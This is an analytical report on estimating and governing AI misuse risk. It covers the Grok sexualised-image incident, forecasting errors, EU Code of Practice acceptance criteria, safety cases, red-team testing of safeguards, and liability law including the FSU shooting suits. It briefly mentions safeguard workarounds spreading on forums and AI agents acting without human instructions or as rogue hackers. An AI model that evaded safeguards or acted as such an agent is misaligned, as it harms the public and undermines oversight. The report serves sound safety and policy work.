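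From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the resulting images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures count images, not individual victims, but the harm would be very serious even if they were much too high.

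Regulators responded within weeks. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Services Act. X restricted the feature after the complaints. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce such images followed in December.

Most published safety policies set no capability threshold for this danger, so following them would not have identified it. It is also not one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but signatories decide for themselves which other risks are systemic.

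The missing test was of the safeguards in the finished product. Another capability evaluation would have added little, since it was already well known that image models could produce these pictures. Testers could have uploaded photographs of consenting adults, asked Grok to undress them, counted how often it complied, and used the results to estimate the harm. Each request took almost no skill and cost users very little, so the number of attempts was bound to be high if the safeguards were weak. A developer that ranked misuses only by the harm from a single success would have ranked this one too low.

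### Causes and checks

Six mistakes account for most of these errors. Each has a check that a developer could carry out before publishing an estimate.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | Virologists expected 40 percent of novices with AI to finish laboratory tasks that 5.2 percent completed | Try the task on a few people who match the threat actor |
| Demand ignored | OpenAI worried about GPT-2 without evidence that propagandists would prefer it to their existing methods | Estimate attempts separately, using evidence of what the actors want and already have |
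| Weak elicitation | Models scored poorly on a hacking benchmark until Project Naptime gave them suitable tools | Repeat the test with better tools and larger budgets |
| Baseline held fixed | A developer in late 2019 could have overestimated the effect of releasing GPT-2 by ignoring newer rival models | List the available alternatives again before each decision |
| Old model tested | Readers cited studies of 2023 models as reassurance about later ones | Give each result an expiry date and retest when a stronger model appears |
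| Harm outside the framework | Most safety policies set no threshold for sexualised images of real people | Compare the list of tests with incident records and complaints, and justify each omission |

OpenAI largely avoided the baseline error in its staged release of GPT-2. When it released a mid-sized version in May 2019, it said that many others could already train a similar system, and it factored this into its decision. Releasing the model in stages made the check easier because the company had to reconsider the alternatives at each stage.

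Some of these checks take little effort. If 40 percent of novices could finish Active Site's tasks, the chance that all ten people in a pilot failed would be 0.6^10, or 0.6 percent, compared with 60 percent if the true rate were 5 percent. Ten failures would therefore have been strong evidence against the virologists' prediction, although a pilot that small couldn't distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent.

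Checks for demand are less reliable. Developers can look at criminal forums, past cases and the price of existing methods, but people may not discuss a misuse until a product makes it easy. Grok's users didn't need to join a forum or find a specialised tool. Developers should also ask how demand would change if the misuse became free and took seconds.

It can be hard to tell why a forecast of misuse was wrong. The 2008 commission may have overestimated terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction or their ability to make them. If terrorists had little interest, a more capable AI model would change little. If they were interested but lacked the skill, a model that supplied it could make a similar forecast come true today, even though the years before 2014 were quiet.

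### How much these cases can prove

These cases attracted attention because they were wrong, so they are not a representative sample of forecasts about misuse. Suppose two groups of developers each make 100 forecasts, and one group gets ten badly wrong while the other gets 50 badly wrong. A researcher who collected ten famous failures from each group couldn't tell which group was more accurate. The cases therefore can't show how often estimates fail, or whether people more often exaggerate danger or underestimate it. Hindsight also makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were.

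These cases can show that experts are capable of making a particular mistake. That is enough to justify a simple check, such as retesting when a better model appears, but not to justify adjusting every forecast in the same direction. A developer who learned only from the 2008 commission would lower its estimates, while one who learned only from the virology survey would move its forecast dates earlier.

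To measure accuracy, researchers need forecasts recorded before the outcome, with a deadline and a clear definition of success, and they must score all of them. The survey by Saeri and colleagues will provide one such test. Its experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 without new countermeasures. If those estimates are right and the conditions hold, the expected number of these risks that cause a catastrophe is at least 1.8. If the risks were also independent, the chance that none of them caused a catastrophe would be at most 0.9^18, or about 15 percent.

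Five years without a catastrophe would therefore count against the experts' estimates, but not decisively. The risks overlap, which makes it more likely that none of them causes a catastrophe, and governments and companies may respond to such warnings with countermeasures. Researchers would learn more, and sooner, from forecasts of smaller yearly outcomes, such as the number of ransomware claims or a model's score on a named test.

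## Deciding whether to proceed and keeping a record that can be judged

A developer may estimate that its model would add $30 million to $160 million a year in ransomware losses. To decide whether to release the model, it must also decide how much added harm is acceptable and how far to trust the estimate. The EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute text, requires signatories to put both decisions in writing.

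### Acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories also explain how they use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why a model that passes is acceptable.

Each signatory sets its own tiers, so a developer with lax tiers could follow every step and still accept a great deal of harm. A developer whose model reaches the top tier must also write a new one, and may be tempted to place it just above the model's latest score. Outsiders should therefore check both what each tier requires and when the developer wrote it.

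Risk regulators often use a different test, that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Companies must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann finds this logic in the Act's rules for high-risk systems. He notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators have to make a value judgement about how much of each harm is acceptable.

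The two tests can lead to different decisions. If a developer accepts up to $100 million of added harm a year, a model that adds $82 million passes the fixed limit. The practicability test would still require a $5 million filter that halved that harm. Using both tests would be sensible, because a fixed limit alone gives a developer no reason to adopt cheap safeguards once its model has passed.

### Setting a safety margin for the ransomware case

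The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, and that people get round the safeguards. The Code's examples of assessment problems are weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

In the ransomware exercise, the developer's threshold is success in 20 percent of runs. Suppose that when the developer repeated earlier cyber tests with better tools, success rates were on average 1.5 times as high. It also expects new tools to raise the model's success rate by a further third before the next assessment. Together these allowances double the measured rate, so the developer should accept the model only if its measured rate is below 10 percent.

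| Allowance for weak elicitation | Allowance for later improvement | Rate must be below | Result needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 percent | No more than 2 successes in 30 runs |
| 1.5 times | 1.33 times | 10 percent | No successes in 30 runs |
| 3 times | 1.33 times | 5 percent | No successes in 59 runs |

The last row allows for the worst past errors, which are too large for an average correction to cover. In Project Naptime, better tools raised one score from 0.24 to 0.76, more than threefold. To protect against an error of that size, a developer needs about twice as many runs, which would come to about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

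Developers should avoid counting the same error twice. If past assessments were too low mainly because elicitation was weak, separate allowances for elicitation and for past accuracy would make the margin larger than the evidence supports.

A very capable model would fail this test, so the decision would depend on its safeguards. In the earlier example, a model without refusals raised the amateurs' chance of gaining control from 10 to 60 percent, and safeguards had to stop 80 percent of groups to keep the average at 20 percent. The amateurs succeed 10 percent of the time without the model, and safeguards cannot lower that figure, so the margin should apply to the increase. Halving the permitted increase from 10 to 5 percentage points means safeguards must stop 90 percent of groups. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need 29 red teams to try and all of them to fail,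 compared with 14 for the 80 percent standard.

As with the threshold itself, the developer should fix these figures before testing.

If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires signatories to make it acceptable before proceeding. They must add safeguards and repeat the analysis, and they may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The Code also recommends that a senior executive who monitors risk not run research or product development, because they would then be judging their own launch.

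### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. Critics can then challenge a single claim and see how much of the argument depends on it, which is difficult with a list of test scores.

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

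Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an invented developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability, so it argues that safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen limit. The argument has three main claims:

- the assistant can push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm;
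- risk on that route stays below the limit while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its response procedures;
- the developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

To support the second claim, a red team tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member needs. The developer then estimates how many novices would give up because of the delay. Clymer and colleagues calculate yearly risk as

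R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. This is the usual expected-harm formula with time added.

Safeguards delay successful misuse. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would have a 40 percent chance of success after 20 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days. The novice now needs 50 days to reach the same chance. This delay removes most of the risk if few novices would persist for more than a month, but very little if most would persist for half a year.

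The model assumes that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the developer releases the assistant. In the earlier ransomware calculation, $42 million of the $82 million in added harm depended on the AI model attracting extra attempts. A safety case using this assumption would miss that part, so a developer would have to estimate new attempts separately.

The hypothetical developer also keeps testing its safeguards after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for ransomware if the criminals had a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not yet cover harms that happen this quickly.

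They also call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and they support many of the narrower claims only with "expert assessment". A safety case can therefore look rigorous while depending on guesses. It is still an improvement if it identifies those guesses, and a developer could strengthen it by paying someone outside the project to argue against it.

### Events that should trigger a new assessment

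Before release, signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one of these conditions arises, they must update the model report they submit to the AI Office. The Code's other triggers for an update are mostly changes in the model, its use or the evidence about it.

| Trigger | Ransomware example |
|---|---|
| A condition the developer identified in advance arises | Criminals can cheaply buy ready-made access to company networks |
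| The model's abilities change | Further training or a new tool raises its score on the network exercise |
| People use the model differently | Another firm builds it into an agent that works unsupervised |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs, even with a similar model | A gang uses a rival model to take over a factory network |
| New evidence undermines the old tests | A better prompt doubles the scores of models that had passed |
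| Safeguards become less effective | A way round the filters spreads on criminal forums |

A developer that deliberately changes a released model must finish reassessing it before releasing the change. Otherwise, signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing has changed. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete more than triples in six months, so developers should treat six months as the longest acceptable gap between updates.

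Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. If a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### What outside evaluators need to see

Outsiders who receive only a developer's scores cannot check the test that produced them. The Code entitles independent evaluators to adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk, that may include the model's written reasoning, its internal data, the developer's standing instructions to it, and earlier test results. Evaluators also need enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can fix software bugs that make the model look weak.

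Independent evaluators also need some freedom from the developer. Signatories need permission to store or analyse what evaluators type during pre-release tests. Under separate rules for testing after release, signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic safety and disclosure rules. Signatories can delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

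Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are too few to find most faults. If a software error spoiled 10 percent of the runs, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office would need 29 samples to reduce that chance below 5 percent. It has the right to ask for more than five.

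A developer that looks for qualified outside evaluators and can't find any may rely on its own tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, that should mean a larger safety margin.

Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions, but need not compile them until the AI Office asks. Developers would be unwise to wait, because an explanation written after an incident is much less convincing than one dated before it.

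### Foreseeability in American negligence law

Courts may examine the same decisions after someone is harmed. In an American negligence claim, the injured person generally must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Foreseeability matters at each stage, and courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm rather than its exact details.

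Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the ransomware calculation, a safeguard that stopped the model from raising success rates would prevent $52 million of harm a year, so a developer that refused to spend $5 million on it would be hard to defend. Juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, but lawyers can use the developer's own figures to make the argument.

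Traditionally, courts didn't hold a defendant responsible for harm caused by another person's deliberate crime, because the criminal chose to commit it. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can't avoid liability by blaming the next burglar. A developer that has assessed ransomware as a likely misuse would similarly struggle to argue that a ransomware attack was unforeseeable.

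The victim must still prove causation, usually on the balance of probabilities. Suppose a model raises criminals' success rate from 5 to 7 percent without causing any attempts to fail. In every 100 attempts, five of the seven successful attacks would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one attack is 2 in 7, or 29 percent. A victim with no other evidence would probably lose. If the rate rose from 10 to 60 percent, the chance would be 83 percent. That chance exceeds 50 percent when a model more than doubles the success rate, so uplift trials could become important evidence in court. Chat logs may provide better evidence, especially if they show that the criminals were stuck before the model helped them.

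Americans generally have no duty to warn others about someone else's plans unless a special relationship creates one. In 1976, California's Supreme Court decided in *Tarasoff* that psychotherapists may have to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. Not every state has followed that decision, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company's relationship with a user is close enough to create a similar duty.

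### The Florida State University suit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing Ikner and OpenAI in federal court (*Complaint*). Her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026).

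Joshi alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT to plan the attack and asked it when the student union was busiest. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her argument that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public". The strength of her case depends on the conversations as a whole, because a question about busy times is ordinary by itself but may look different after questions about shootings. It is also clearly foreseeable that some users of a popular chatbot will plan violence, so Joshi can argue that OpenAI should have prepared for such users even if it had never heard of Ikner.

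OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the shooter's plan and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. Reason adds that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent, and on this view the company is no more responsible than a library would be.

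They disagree partly about what OpenAI had to foresee. The general danger was foreseeable, but a duty to warn would probably require signs that this particular user was dangerous. A court could therefore accept OpenAI's argument about warnings and still let Joshi try to prove that the product's design was defective.

False alarms make a duty to warn hard to carry out. Suppose ten of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a monitoring system detects nine of them but wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. The system would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which would overwhelm the police and invade many innocent people's privacy. If trained reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms, about 100 would remain alongside the nine real cases. That would be far more manageable, so evidence about what OpenAI's monitoring could do at the time should matter a lot.

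The parties also disagree about free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A May 2025 order in another Florida case, Megan Garcia's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death, gives Joshi some support. Garcia (2025) cites the order in written testimony to the US Senate. The judge granted the company's motion to dismiss only in part and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The order does not bind the court hearing Joshi's case, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

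A survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

### States, campaign groups and the Senate

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, failing to warn users of its dangers, and aiding mass shooters. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

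Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, making similar complaints about how it had presented ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. A developer's internal assessments matter in lawsuits about marketing because lawyers can compare them with what the company told the public.

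In November, four campaign groups filed a broader complaint in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order under California's law against unfair business practices. Many of its examples involve AI agents that acted without human instructions, so only part of the case concerns misuse.

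The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites the Google DeepMind safety paper by Shah and colleagues, which describes how the company chooses misuses to test. These statements are good evidence that the companies anticipated serious harm in general, but much weaker evidence that any of them ignored a particular precaution.

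In September, senators from both parties called for statutes imposing civil and criminal liability on companies that make or use advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give the companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents.

Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is a suitable standard for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk they pose to others. The victim of an unavoidable accident would have no claim in negligence. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would compensate that victim, but a careful assessment would help the developer less in court.

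### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes the strict approach, so claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused their damage. The directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

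Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when deciding whether it is defective. According to a recital, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Extortion hardly fits that description, so crime victims may struggle to show that a model was defective just because criminals could use it. If they prove a defect, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to them.

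The manufacturing firm in the ransomware case could not claim under the directive, which is open only to individuals and doesn't cover business losses. If the same group attacked a hospital and a patient suffered as a result, the patient could try to claim.

Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence will be hard to use if other developers were already running a test that would have found the defect.

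### How hindsight distorts judgement

People who know that harm occurred tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people about a precaution that a city could take against flood damage to a riverside property. Among those who saw the evidence as if at a hearing before any flood, 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution. Among those who saw equivalent evidence as if at a trial after a flood, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it.

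On a panel of 12, that is the difference between about three people and seven. Kamin and Rachlinski also gave some participants instructions meant to counter the bias, but these made no significant difference. The experiment used an invented case about a flood, so the size of the effect could be different for AI. But many later studies have also found hindsight bias, so the direction of the effect is well established.

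A developer can't prevent this bias, but it can keep a dated record of its original estimate and reasons. Reviewers can then also judge each forecast as one of many. If a developer correctly gives each of 20 independent misuses a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm in a year, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A single case of serious harm is therefore weak evidence that the developer assessed the risks carelessly.

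Reviewers could also judge an assessment without knowing whether harm followed. An investigator could mix the disputed assessment with 19 others that preceded no harm, and ask experts which is the weakest. If they rarely pick the disputed one, the developer's work was probably no worse than usual, though the experts might still find all 20 poor.

### The risk of writing everything down

A thorough assessment shows that a developer took care, but also proves that it foresaw the danger. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the most honest companies create the most evidence against themselves. Punitive damages may depend on whether a company knew of a danger and released the product anyway. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candid documents.

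They also give the opposing argument, that developers can point to their warnings and safeguards as evidence of responsible conduct. How well this works depends on what the developer did next. A memo that identifies a danger and recommends a cheap safeguard helps the developer if it adopted the safeguard or had a good reason to choose another, but is very damaging if the developer ignored it.

Keeping no records is also a poor defence. A court can find that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the danger even if this one wrote nothing down, and the company would then have no evidence that it took care. Signatories of the EU's Code have to document their assessments anyway, and a manufacturer without records would struggle to answer a disclosure order.

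Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to stay silent. American federal courts don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. The rule doesn't cover a risk assessment written before the accident. The EU's Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Similar protection for early assessments might encourage candour, but full protection would also hide the best evidence of recklessness. It might be better to protect only companies that acted on their findings.

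### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should be able to answer these questions from documents that the developer wrote before release.

| Question | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Why did the developer leave out each foreseeable misuse it did not test? | A serious harm that fell outside the company's usual categories |
| Could two evaluators design similar tests from the description of the threat actor? | A description so vague that the developer could adjust it to suit the result |
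| What evidence suggests that the actor would fail at the bottleneck? | A test of something criminals can already do or buy |
| How did people with the actor's skills perform on the proxy task? | A task much easier or harder than the real step |
| When did the developer fix the threshold and the number of runs? | A standard changed after the result was known |
| Was the score still rising at the largest computing budget? | Weak elicitation |
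| Could the actor really use every model in the baseline? | Uplift that looks small because the comparison was unrealistic |
| How large an effect could the human trial have missed? | An inconclusive result presented as proof of safety |
| Where did the estimated number of attempts come from? | An estimate of harm that covers only the success rate |
| Which past errors does the safety margin reflect? | A margin chosen so that the model would pass |
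| Which claim in the safety case would reverse the decision if it were false? | An argument that depends on an untested opinion |
| Could the actor finish before the developer responds to a failed safeguard? | A response plan slower than the attack |
| Which events would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model? | A decision that nobody expects to revisit |
| Who could have stopped the release, and did anyone object? | Approval by people who mainly stood to gain from the launch |
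| Do the company's public statements match its internal assessment? | Marketing that hides a known danger |
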